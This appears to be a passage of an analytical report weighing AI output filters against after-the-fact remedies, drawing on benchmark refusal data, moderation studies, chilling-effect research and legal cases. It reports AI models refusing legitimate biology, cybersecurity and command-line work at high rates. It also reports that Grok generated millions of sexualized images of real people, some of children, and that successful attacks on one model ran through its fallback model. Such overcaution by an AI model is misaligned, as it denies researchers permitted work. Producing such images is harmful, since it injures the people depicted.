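Companies that test AI models showed more clearly which subjects the first filters affected, because they sent Fable 5 questions they knew to be harmless. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, collects results from before the June suspension.

The testing company Vals AI reported refusals from Fable 5 on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It scored the model twice, first letting Opus 4.8 answer the questions the filters blocked and then counting every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Its score on the company's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a customer who read only that index would have seen little sign of the filters.

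Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that about 8% of the tasks in its general index went to Opus 4.8, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35%. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks it did itself and 17.6% on tasks that the filters diverted partway. The diverted tasks leaned towards science and could have been harder, which may explain some of the gap.

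The best comparison comes from scores Anthropic published in September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done through a computer's command line, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) attributes the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity filters intervening in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Fable scored about one-twelfth lower than Mythos even though a weaker model took over the blocked tasks. Command-line work may be an unusually hard case for filters, since a harmless system repair can involve many of the same steps as an intrusion.

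### Other error rates

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published one of the first error rates for a filter of this kind. They trained filters to block information about chemical weapons and tested them on real traffic to Claude, where refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype, tuned to resist attacks, refused substantially more.

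An increase of 0.38 percentage points would mean 380,000 extra refusals in 100 million requests. The figure includes correct refusals, but nearly all of the added ones were probably mistakes if real weapons requests are as rare as in the example. It comes from a narrow filter on a much weaker model, so it is limited evidence about Fable.

In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) studied a later point of control, after an AI tool has drawn up a plan to edit human DNA but before anyone has ordered the materials. Their software allows the plan, flags it for a person to review, or refuses it. It refused none of the 288 legitimate plans they tested.

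That result is weaker evidence than it seems. If the 288 plans had been unrelated, zero refusals would mean, with 95% confidence, that the true rate of wrongful refusal was at most about 1%. But the researchers built all the plans from three templates. If only the templates count as separate cases, the upper limit rises to about 63%. Ali and colleagues report both numbers. More developers should do the same, because a company could get an equally reassuring result by testing thousands of slight rewordings of the same few safe questions.

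They also tested whether software could recognise toxins from their protein sequences, using safe stand-ins for the dangerous ones. A purpose-built classifier caught 72% of the stand-ins, though the sample left that figure uncertain, from 43% to 89%, and it wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless sequences. At these rates, if one design in 1,000 were dangerous, the classifier would flag about 15 harmless designs for each dangerous one it caught.

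The researchers then gave 200 sequences, half toxin stand-ins and half harmless, to five general language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-v4-flash. The models did not screen them reliably. Whether a model would judge a sequence depended heavily on the type of sequence, so Ali and colleagues warn against computing error rates only from the answers, and they recorded refusals separately from answers and technical failures. If error rates counted only answers, a model that refused to judge 90 harmless sequences and correctly cleared another ten would have a perfect score, despite being useless to the people who submitted the 90.

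Researchers also have tests for over-refusal, meaning a model's refusal of safe requests. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 safe questions with alarming words in them, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench, published by Justin Cui and colleagues a year later, has about 80,000 safe prompts that look harmful. It also includes toxic prompts, and models that refused more of those tended to refuse more of the safe ones too. Both tests use deliberately awkward questions, so their results don't show how often a model refuses ordinary requests. They are good for comparing two versions of a model but less informative about Fable's filters, which mostly stop real research questions rather than innocent questions with frightening words.

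Social media companies have longer records than AI companies. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, it estimated that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. It had removed less than 1% of all posts, and had mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of all posts.

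Fewer than one or two in ten of Meta's removals are wrongful, a far lower share than 505 wrongful blocks for each correct one. Most of the difference arises because posts that break Meta's rules are much more common than requests for help with a weapon. Meta also judges correctness by its own rules, so a lawful post that breaks them counts as a correct removal. If users published 200 billion posts in a quarter, mistakes on even 0.1% of them would come to 200 million.

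YouTube's figures come from disputes filed by users. Its Content ID system compares uploads with works that copyright owners have registered. When the system finds a match, the owner can block the video or take its advertising income. In the first half of 2021 the system made about 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed around 3.7 million, or 0.5%, and won 60% of those disputes. By 2024 the system was making more than two billion claims a year, and uploaders still disputed fewer than 1%.

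Those disputes confirm about 2.2 million mistaken claims in six months, or 0.3% of the total. The true number is certainly higher, because some people don't know they can object, and others don't think a short clip is worth a dispute with a record company. But each dispute ends in a decision that YouTube can count. If Anthropic published how many of its users' reports of wrongful blocks were justified, outsiders would have a comparable minimum count of its mistaken blocks.

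### Who loses the most

Fable 5's launch figure, that the filter interrupts fewer than 5% of sessions, is an average, and users' experiences could differ widely. Suppose 3% of sessions are about biology, and the filter interrupts all of them but only 1% of the others. The overall rate would be just under 4%. Most people would find the filter a minor nuisance, but the product would not work for biologists.

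Counting by session also favours short conversations. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blog post, points out that an AI agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and that the classifier may stop any of them. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, a single question almost always goes through, but a 500-step job has about a 39% chance of at least one block. Anthropic advertised Fable 5 as having its largest lead on long, complex tasks, which are the ones a filter is most likely to interrupt.

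Filters hinder lawful work most in medicine and security research because good and bad uses look most alike there. A penetration tester looks for the same weaknesses as an attacker, and the only difference is the owner's permission, which is not in the text. Anthropic tells users on its help page to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, even though Fable can assist with routine work. In medicine, the August update helped patients and doctors a good deal, but it helped chemists designing drugs much less.

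A wrongful block also harms some people more than others. If one wrongly blocked request in 100 comes from a drug developer who loses 100 times as much as each of the other users, that request accounts for about half of the total loss. In a count of wrongful blocks, however, it has the same weight as a blocked homework question.

Anthropic's false positive rate leaves out more of this loss, because it doesn't count blocks on legitimate dual-use research. According to the help page, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology filter stops before the model produces any output. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks, and it chose biology partly because the false positive rate there is among its lowest. That is reasonable for a student who rarely triggers the filter, but a researcher in a dual-use field can be blocked and charged regularly without raising the false positive rate.

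A well-designed filter can still block lawful use mostly in a few fields. Detailed questions about viruses are probably more likely to lead to harm than questions about poetry, so a good filter would block more of them. Loosening the filter for everyone is a poor way to help researchers, because it also lets attackers' questions through.

### Fallback, second looks and partial answers

A fallback model, which answers requests the filters block, reduces the loss from each wrongful block but not the number of blocks. On GPQA exam questions, using Opus 4.8 as the fallback raised the score by almost 38 points to 93.18%, which left little room for Fable to do better. The fallback helped less on the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam, where the pass rate was 17.6% for diverted tasks and 22.8% for the rest. The assumption that a fallback recovers 90% of the lost value is therefore plausible for a student's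 question but doubtful for a week of automated research.

When a company sends blocked requests to its second-best model, users lose less as that model improves, provided it stays safe enough to answer them. Anthropic now sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5, which is stronger than Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, Opus 5 answers biology and chemistry questions without passing them to another model because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those fields.

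Some of the loss comes from how the switch works. In Anthropic's apps, a conversation that has fallen back stays on Opus until the user switches it back, so a mistake about one question can affect many later ones. Businesses that connect their own software to Fable get no fallback unless they set one up, and their users may see only an error. The fallback model can also be a security weakness. paddo notes that in Anthropic's attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. An attacker who gets past the fallback model's filters still gets less help than Fable could have given, but a developer should include the remaining harm in its calculation.

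A second check reduces the number of mistakes directly. On Opus 5, a quick check reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the text more carefully. Suppose that a second check in the opening example clears 95% of the lawful requests that the first had stopped and still catches 98% of the harmful ones. Wrongful blocks fall from 500,000 to about 25,000, or 26 for each correct one, but the service misses about 20 more harmful requests. Whether the second check is worthwhile again depends on the size of the harm. If each missed request does 8,000 units of unrepaired harm, those 20 add 160,000 units, while clearing 475,000 lawful requests prevents 475,000. The second check is worthwhile even at that level of harm, unless a fallback already gives blocked users most of what they wanted.

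A model can give a partial answer, which explains what is safe to explain and leaves out the dangerous details. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5 in August 2025 under the name "safe completions", training the model to judge whether its answer is safe and not only what the user seems to intend. A student who asks how a virus's genes affect its spread could get the textbook explanation without laboratory instructions. That is better than a refusal, and it doesn't require the model to guess who is asking.

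Partial answers help professionals much less, because they usually know the textbook explanation already and need the part that the model leaves out. Partial answers can also mislead readers who aren't told about the omission, since they may mistake a deliberately vague answer for the best one available and base a decision on it. A short notice that some technical details are missing would prevent this with little downside.

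### Verified access and limited tools

Verified access addresses the concentrated losses by letting a developer relax one filter for the people that filter hurts most. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two verification programs through which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The life sciences program loosens only the filters on professional biology, so an approved vaccine laboratory still can't use the model to write attack code.

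Suppose verified professionals would have received 200,000 of the 500,000 wrongful blocks in the opening example. If none of the 990 harmful requests came from them, exempting them would cut the ratio from 505 wrongful blocks for each correct one to about 303. The exemption would make sense even if one of them, or somebody using a stolen account, sent one harmful request among those 200,000, because that rate is far below the strictest threshold of 1 in 8,001. But the calculation assumes no fallback. If a fallback recovers 90% of the loss, the threshold drops to 1 in 80,001, which leaves much less room for mistakes in the vetting.

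A developer can also limit what the tool does. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. Pogorelec reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through it without joining the cybersecurity verification program. The product confines the model to a defensive job, so Anthropic has less need to work out each customer's intentions. This approach suits routine work with a clear purpose, such as checking code, but it would be much harder to build for open-ended research, where nobody knows the next question in advance.

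Verified access can also depend on where people work. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only certain US organisations could use it, while Anthropic worked with the government to admit more in the US and abroad. A vaccine researcher in Nairobi could do the same work as one in Boston and still get only the fallback model.

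## Whether advance review discourages people from speaking

A count of wrongful blocks leaves out the questions that people never ask because they expect a refusal or do not want anyone to see the question. Nobody can count these directly, but some communities on Facebook and Wikipedia have switched from removing bad contributions afterward to approving contributions first, and researchers have compared what people submitted before and after the switch.

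### Facebook groups that began approving posts

The people who run a Facebook group can turn on "post approvals", which holds each member's post until one of them accepts it. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Post Approvals in Online Communities*, studied 8,767 groups that turned it on in 2021. They matched these groups with others that had left their moderation settings alone and had similar activity, reports and deletions over the previous four weeks. They excluded 1,426 of the adopting groups from the comparison because they found no good match for them.

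In the average group, published posts fell from about 80 a day to about 30, while the matched groups had no such fall. The drop occurred partly because the average group approved only about 63% of submissions. Members also submitted less, attempting 76 posts on the first day after the change and 58 on the twenty-eighth.

On these figures, members never submitted roughly 22 of the 50 missing posts, more than two-fifths of the decline, and group leaders held back the other 28. Approving 63% of the 58 submitted posts would leave 37 rather than 30, but the 63% counts every group equally. Busy groups affect the daily totals more and presumably approved a smaller share.

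Attempts to post on the first day were only slightly below the old level, so announcing a review probably did not put many people off. Members seem more likely to have lost interest after waiting for a decision or getting a refusal. Posting also fell somewhat more in groups that were slow to approve posts, which suggests that delay matters as well as refusal. The average wait was longer than about six hours in a quarter of the groups.

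Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the groups ended up with fewer but better posts. Members reported 0.75% of posts before the change and 0.10% after it, while in the matched groups the share fell only from 0.78% to 0.60%. Comments per post rose from 7.6 to 13.4, while the matched groups started at 7.4 and saw no similar rise. The comments are weaker evidence of quality than the reports, because members with fewer posts to choose from would probably comment more on each one even if the posts were no better. Total comments fell from 402 a day to 233.

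How much the group lost depends on which posts people stopped submitting. Spam can't account for the drop of about a quarter in attempts, because fewer than one post in 100 had drawn a report before the change. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the setting discouraged poor posts or all posts, or whether it affected newcomers more than regular members.

The study followed the groups for only four weeks. The groups chose the setting themselves, often just after a surge in comments and reports. Some of the later decline may be the end of that surge. Matching reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Cheng worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, and Horta Ribeiro did most of the work as an intern there.

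### Seventeen Wikipedias

Wikipedia normally publishes edits at once, and volunteers undo bad ones later. In 2008 the German edition began using FlaggedRevs, software that holds edits by new or unregistered users until a trusted volunteer approves them. Until then, most readers see the last approved version. Trusted editors' changes still appear immediately, and the German edition grants editors that status automatically once they have made 300 edits and explained at least 30 of them.

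In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) examined 17 language editions of Wikipedia for a year before and a year after each adopted FlaggedRevs. They estimated each edition's trend beforehand and tested whether it shifted when FlaggedRevs began. Because the editions differ greatly in size, the researchers expressed each change in standard deviations, relative to how much that edition's monthly figures usually vary.

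FlaggedRevs was very effective at its main job, which was to keep bad edits from readers. The number of edits that readers could see and that someone later undid fell by 1.78 standard deviations among people without accounts and by 1.76 among those making their first edits with an account. The share of edits that volunteers rejected hardly changed, however, so the system apparently did not teach people to make better edits.

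The effect of review on participation is less clear. First-time editors with accounts made as many edits as before. Edits by people without accounts fell by 0.63 standard deviations, but Tran and colleagues treat this as weak evidence because, they write, it fails a stricter test that corrects for running several tests. However, their table gives a 0.3% probability of seeing a fall this large by chance, which is within their stricter limit of 0.625%. The evidence that review put off the least committed contributors is therefore stronger than they suggest.

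They also checked whether newcomers came back within 60 days. Before FlaggedRevs, among new account holders whose first edits had not survived, about 67% returned. The system lowered that rate by only about 2%.

The researchers conclude that any side effects were moderate at most. They estimate that their method would usually detect an immediate change of 0.4 standard deviations. If an edition gets 10,000 edits a month with a standard deviation of 2,000, that is a change of 800 edits, or 8%, and the study could easily miss a smaller loss. Their description is fair, but it doesn't rule out a loss that a small community would notice.

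### Why many editors disliked it anyway

If FlaggedRevs hid vandalism with so few drawbacks, its unpopularity needs explaining. In *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation*, Tran, Take and colleagues (2024) analysed 67 documents, mostly editors' debates about the system, and interviewed seven people who knew it well.

Many editors objected to ranking reviewers above everyone else, because Wikipedia had let almost anyone edit or undo an edit. An administrator of the Farsi edition said the wait for review "takes away the instant gratification" that volunteers get in place of pay. Reviewers also disagreed about whether they should only stop obvious vandalism or also check facts and prose.

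Reviewing also took more time than many communities had. Among pages with edits awaiting review, the median wait was two hours on the German edition, nearly two weeks on the Russian and 27 days on the Ukrainian. These figures somewhat overstate the usual wait, because slow cases stay in the queue longer. But one unreviewed edit holds up later edits to the same page, so a neglected article can become badly out of date.

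Newspapers that review readers' comments before publishing them may have to limit when people can comment. *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (Schluger, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the New York Times, which reviews comments this way, opened its top stories to comments for only eight hours on weekdays, even with software to help. Readers who arrived later could not comment, however harmless their opinions.

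In 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, stopped installing FlaggedRevs on more editions. One interviewee had asked colleagues for data showing that the system did harm, and found only "a feeling it's bad". Administrators of the Hungarian edition switched it off for a while to see whether more newcomers would stay. They noticed no difference and switched it back on. German editors had voted 905 to 362 to keep it after a one-year trial.

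So the resistance is poor evidence that review drove contributors away. Much of it concerned status and workload, and the software was old and badly maintained. Those are still good reasons for volunteers to reject a system they have to run themselves.

### Why the two results differ

The most important difference is probably that Facebook's setting made every ordinary member wait, whereas FlaggedRevs exempted the experienced editors who write most of Wikipedia. Even a large fall in edits by people without accounts would therefore have little effect on the total.

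Facebook's group leaders also seem to have become stricter. Members had reported fewer than one post in 100, but leaders refused more than a third of submissions once they had to approve each one. This fits Emerson's prediction that a licenser will suppress more than a prosecutor. The prediction failed on Wikipedia, where the rejection rate stayed about the same. Wikipedia's reviewers could reject edits just as easily, but they were mostly making the same decisions earlier.

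The contributions also differ. A post in a group often starts a conversation, and people may have lost interest by the next day, while a corrected date in an encyclopedia is still useful a week later. The Facebook study also compared thousands of groups, so it could detect effects that a study of 17 wikis might miss.

### Silence from fear of being watched

Dealing with harm afterward can also silence people, if they avoid lawful subjects for fear of attracting attention. The best-known measurement is in Penney's 2016 article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. Penney counted monthly views, from January 2012 to August 2014, of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". During that period, in June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former intelligence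 contractor, about US government surveillance of the internet.

Article views fell immediately by more than 30%. The drop was just under 25% when Penney excluded the article on Hamas, which had spiked in readership because of two wars in Gaza. Views of the remaining articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month before June 2013, but fell by about 26,000 a month afterward.

However, views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% that month, which leaves only the other ten percentage points to attribute to surveillance. The gap is smaller still in a closer comparison. Views of the 30 articles that people rated as most sensitive fell by about 26%, while views of a group of articles about security agencies, which should not have worried anyone, fell by about 19%. Penney calls the second fall statistically insignificant, but his table puts the probability of its arising by chance at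 1%, which most researchers would call significant. After a further correction for how each month's views depend on the previous month's, the second fall is no longer significant, but the fall for the sensitive articles still is. Views of articles about infrastructure, such as bridges and ports, fell by only 2%.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the study's care but notes that its article counts cover only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole cover all devices, so the two series aren't fully comparable. The move to phones could explain part of the long decline but is unlikely to explain a sudden drop in one month. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the June fall look larger than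 it was.

I think the study is good evidence that some readers stayed away, but not that a quarter of them did. In a study that Penney cites, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5%.

These readers had little reason to fear a court, unlike the cautious speaker in Schauer's theory. Penney asked 415 people to rate the 48 topics from 1 to 5. On average, they rated their chance of getting into trouble for reading about a topic at 1.95, but their chance of avoiding it if they knew the government was watching at 2.62. Festic, Buchi and colleagues tested the effect of surveillance more directly, in a field experiment on a representative sample. They found that monitoring people's data causes self-censorship, with no evidence that the effect varied between social groups.

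Legal threats may well deter people more, because they name a particular person. Tushnet (2016), in *Empirical analysis of chilling effects*, pointed to separate research by Penney on takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Under that American law, a website protects itself from liability by removing material when a copyright owner complains. The person who posted it can object, but must supply a name and address, make a statement under penalty of perjury and accept a federal court's jurisdiction. Someone who has posted a lawful parody may decide objecting isn't worth the risk.

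Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield found in 2016 that nearly 30% of the takedown requests they examined were of questionable validity. That figure does not measure how many people stopped posting because of those requests.

### What people ask AI systems

There seems to be little published evidence on whether refusals, monitoring or bans change what people ask AI systems. The studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly record attitudes, and suggest that people worry about privacy but confide in chatbots anyway. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. It found that 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, but that there was a "stark disconnect" between users' concerns and their behaviour.

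According to DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, published in August 2026, a third of users tell chatbots things that they keep from other people. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has an interest in such results. CyberInsider reports that only 25% of the survey's respondents knew that courts or police could obtain chatbot records. Some users may therefore be candid only because they don't know this. A widely reported prosecution based on somebody's chats could discourage people from asking chatbots questions, as the Snowden documents apparently discouraged people from reading about terrorism.

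People censor themselves when they expect someone they know to see their questions. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) examines people who share one AI account. Some avoided certain topics or wrote more formally, and others deleted chats or opened a separate account for personal matters. They were sometimes more self-conscious with close friends and siblings than with strangers. They feared embarrassment, which a company's filter may not cause.

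Research on AI refusals has measured how people feel about them. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial answers the least negative. How the model responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in participants' ethical judgments, and the user's intent accounted for almost none. The experiment did not follow people long enough to show whether annoyed users ask less afterward or just reword the question.

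### From public posts to private questions

The Facebook and Wikipedia findings apply only partly to AI. A person who asks a chatbot a question has no audience or reviewer to wait for and can reword a blocked question immediately, so one refusal probably discourages an AI user less than a rejected post discourages a group member.

Repeated refusals could have a larger effect. Attempts on Facebook fell over several weeks as members got used to the new system. A virologist whom Fable 5 blocks every day will probably stop asking it about viruses. The number of blocks would then fall, and the developer might wrongly conclude that its filter had improved.

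Users also have to notice a refusal before it can discourage them. A Facebook member can look for a post and see that it is missing, but according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), silent refusals make it harder for people to recognise when a model is limiting what they can learn. Users who don't notice the limit may go on asking questions as before.

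Penney's readers are a closer comparison because they were looking up lawful information in private. His result counts against both ways of controlling AI outputs. An advance filter has to process every request, but it could in principle delete each one immediately. A ban for repeated misuse requires the company to keep records. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that chats reviewed by people can remain on file for up to three years after the user deletes them. One company may keep flagged conversations for two years and the safety scores for seven. A student who worries about such records has a reason not to ask about viruses, even if the filter would have allowed her question.

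Wikipedia editors earn exemption from review through their record, without an employer to vouch for them. AI companies have mostly not used this idea, but a developer could loosen some filters for people with a long history of harmless use. This would suit filters for less serious harms, because an attacker could build up such a history too, and one answer about a pathogen can do far more damage than one bad edit.

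Developers already have the data to measure how much their filters discourage people from asking questions. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August, it could have checked whether users whom the old filter had blocked began to ask more biology questions. A better test would compare users whose requests scored just above a filter's cut-off with those just below it. Both groups would have asked nearly the same things, so any difference in what they asked over the following month would probably be due to the block.

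## Whether remedies after the fact stop or repair the harm

Letting an AI output through and correcting any harm later makes sense only if the remedy works. In the formula for the blocking threshold, *r* is the share of a harm that later remedies prevent or repair. Removal can limit how far a harmful post spreads, punishment can discourage the next one, and damages can compensate the victim. Most of the evidence comes from social media and the courts, because AI companies publish little about what happens after a harmful answer.

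### How much a late removal prevents

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, calculate the effect of removing a post using a model in which harmful posts spread somewhat like infections. Each harmful post can prompt other people to write or share more, and those posts can prompt others. Let *n* be the average number of harmful posts that one post directly causes. If *n* is below 1, the chain eventually dies out and contains an average of 1/(1−*n*) posts, including the first.

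If the platform deletes each post after a fixed time, and the post has directly caused only *m* others by then, the average chain shrinks to 1/(1−*m*). Removal therefore prevents a share of the harm equal to (*n*−*m*)/(1−*m*). How close *m* is to *n* depends on the post's half-life, the time it takes to cause half of its direct responses. The estimated half-lives in 2023 were 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and almost nine days on YouTube.

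The researchers fitted the model to 2022 tweets with the hashtag #climatescam, which people use to dispute climate change. A typical value of *n* was 0.75, with a half-life of about 7.5 minutes. If the platform removes nothing, the average chain is four posts long. If it deletes every post after 7.5 minutes, each post causes only 0.375 others and the average chain falls to 1.6 posts, which prevents 60% of the harm. The table applies the same formula to longer delays.

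| Time until removal | Posts directly caused (*m*) | Average chain | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 0.375 | 1.6 posts | 60% |
| 1 hour | 0.52 | 2.1 posts | 47% |
| 24 hours | 0.65 | 2.8 posts | 29% |
| 48 hours | 0.66 | 3.0 posts | 26% |

The first hour matters far more than the second day. Cutting a statutory deadline from 48 hours to 24 would gain only about three percentage points on posts like these.

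Removal also prevents more harm when posts are highly contagious, because each further post it prevents would have led to others. For tweets with the nationalist hashtag #americafirst, *n* was only 0.44, and removal after 24 hours prevented about 13% of the harm. The platform would have to remove them within 2.2 hours to prevent 20%.

These figures depend on the generous assumption that the platform finds and deletes every harmful post in the chain equally fast. They also count posts rather than the people who saw them, and are calculated as if everything under a hashtag spreads the way harmful posts do. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) reports much larger effects from a model in which a platform stops a whole false story at once. In that model, stopping the story within 30 minutes cut total posts by 93.8%,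 and stopping it after four hours cut them by 55.6%.

Real platforms take much longer to remove content. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined about 510,000 removals of illegal content that five companies reported to an EU database in 2024. They estimated the average time from posting to removal at 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. In their simulation, removal within nine hours on average kept at least 95% of illegal content out of circulation. Removal after an average of one day reduced the number of people who saw any of it by only about 60%, and removal after 46 days had almost no effect.

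YouTube's average is misleading because more than 90% of its removals were for copyright. YouTube took about 12 days to remove hate speech. Even TikTok, the fastest of the five, took about six days to remove intimate images shared without consent.

The companies' own reports for 2024 give a median response time to a complaint of less than 24 hours, so most of the delay probably comes before anyone reports the post. A legal deadline that starts with a complaint can't shorten that earlier delay.

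These findings matter for AI outputs only when the model posts in public, as Grok does on X, or when a user publishes what the model wrote.

### The 48-hour rule in the Take It Down Act

The best-known American deadline of this kind covers intimate images shared without the subject's consent. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) explains that the law makes sharing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid report. The law covers both real photographs and "digital forgeries" made with AI.

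The law's criminal part applied at once, but platforms had a year to comply. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to give people a way to report images, and they must also remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can seek up to $53,088 for each violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026).

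A 2024 experiment on X suggests that legal pressure of this kind works. According to Techopedia, researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images of people who did not exist, then reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own rule against nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in three weeks. A site that ignores a valid copyright notice can become liable for damages, whereas at that time it risked much less by ignoring a complaint about nudity. Hindi (2026), writing for the University of Michigan, where some of the researchers work, presents the result as evidence that legal pressure matters. The experiment covered one platform and a small number of images, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

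The record since May consists mostly of warnings and criminal cases. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act. It also wrote to 12 "nudify" sites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, but noted that its letter was not a formal finding of a violation. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), from the campaign group NCOSE, reports the first seizures of website domains under the Act. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims what to do if a platform doesn't respond within 48 hours.

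The first prison sentence under the Take It Down Act also came that month. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler received 15 years for crimes that included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. Because the sentence also covered the threats, it is impossible to say how much of it was for the images.

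There seem to be no public totals of how many requests platforms have received, how many they met in time and how many were false. On the day of the deadline, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asked companies to add these numbers to their transparency reports. Without the numbers, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the rule is working.

Even perfect compliance would leave victims with a lot of work. In *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people who had tried to get intimate images removed before the rule took effect, and those people described reporting systems as hostile, opaque and ineffective. Other users can copy an image and upload it again, even after the original poster is no longer on the platform. Platforms can catch identical copies with a digital fingerprint, but an AI tool can make a slightly different fake from the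 same photograph in seconds. The victim then has to find and report the new one.

### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok replies publicly from its own account on X, so a stranger could ask it to put a woman in a bikini or pose her sexually, and anyone could see the result. The Decoder dates the flood of images to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

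*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated about 3 million sexualized images of men, women and children. It examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced in 11 days, and found that 12,995 were sexualized and that 101 of these probably showed children. Scaling up from those 101 gives an estimated 23,338 such images of children, with a plausible range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

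The larger estimate probably includes some images that harmed nobody. Belanger (2026), in *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, warned that the estimate may be inflated because the non-profit did not examine users' requests. Some of the adults shown may have consented, and some may not be real people. But even if only a tenth of the 3 million images harmed someone, that would be 300,000 images.

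X limited the feature to paying customers on 8 and 9 January. On 14 January, two weeks after the surge in images began, it announced new restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives an average of 190 images a minute. At that rate, each further day without a restriction added about 270,000 images. The separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people after X added its block.

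Removing existing images took longer than stopping new ones. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the non-profit found that 29% of the sexualized images of minors in its sample were still available after the restrictions. These images were illegal or close to it and were getting worldwide attention, and X controlled the site that hosted them. Removal is unlikely to go better without these advantages.

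Over the next months, police arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases because X had reported them, according to Techdirt. Victims sued xAI, and xAI sued one of its users. Belanger found that a victim who asks Grok itself to delete an image may accept xAI's terms of service by doing so and have to sue in a court the company chooses.

These measures may discourage future users and may eventually lead to compensation for some victims. They can't delete the copies people saved or make a woman's colleagues forget a picture that appeared under her name. Even if the 48-hour rule had already applied to platforms, it would have helped only people who knew an image of them existed, and each could have waited two more days while it spread.

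Blocking would have burdened lawful users fairly little here. About 65% of the sampled images were sexualized, so even turning off the whole image tool would have stopped nearly two sexualized images for each image of any other kind. The hypothetical filter, by comparison, made 505 wrongful blocks for each correct one. A narrower block on sexual edits to photographs of real people would have burdened lawful users even less, and xAI apparently needed only days to build one for X.

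### Lawful posts that disappear after a complaint

Later removal can also silence people who have done nothing wrong. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield found nearly 30% of copyright takedown requests questionable, with a main sample drawn from more than 108 million requests. Software had sent most of these, nearly all to Google's search engine. About one request in 25 named material that plainly wasn't the copyrighted work. Many of the other questionable requests identified the work badly or concerned a use that might have been lawful, so not all of them were wrong.

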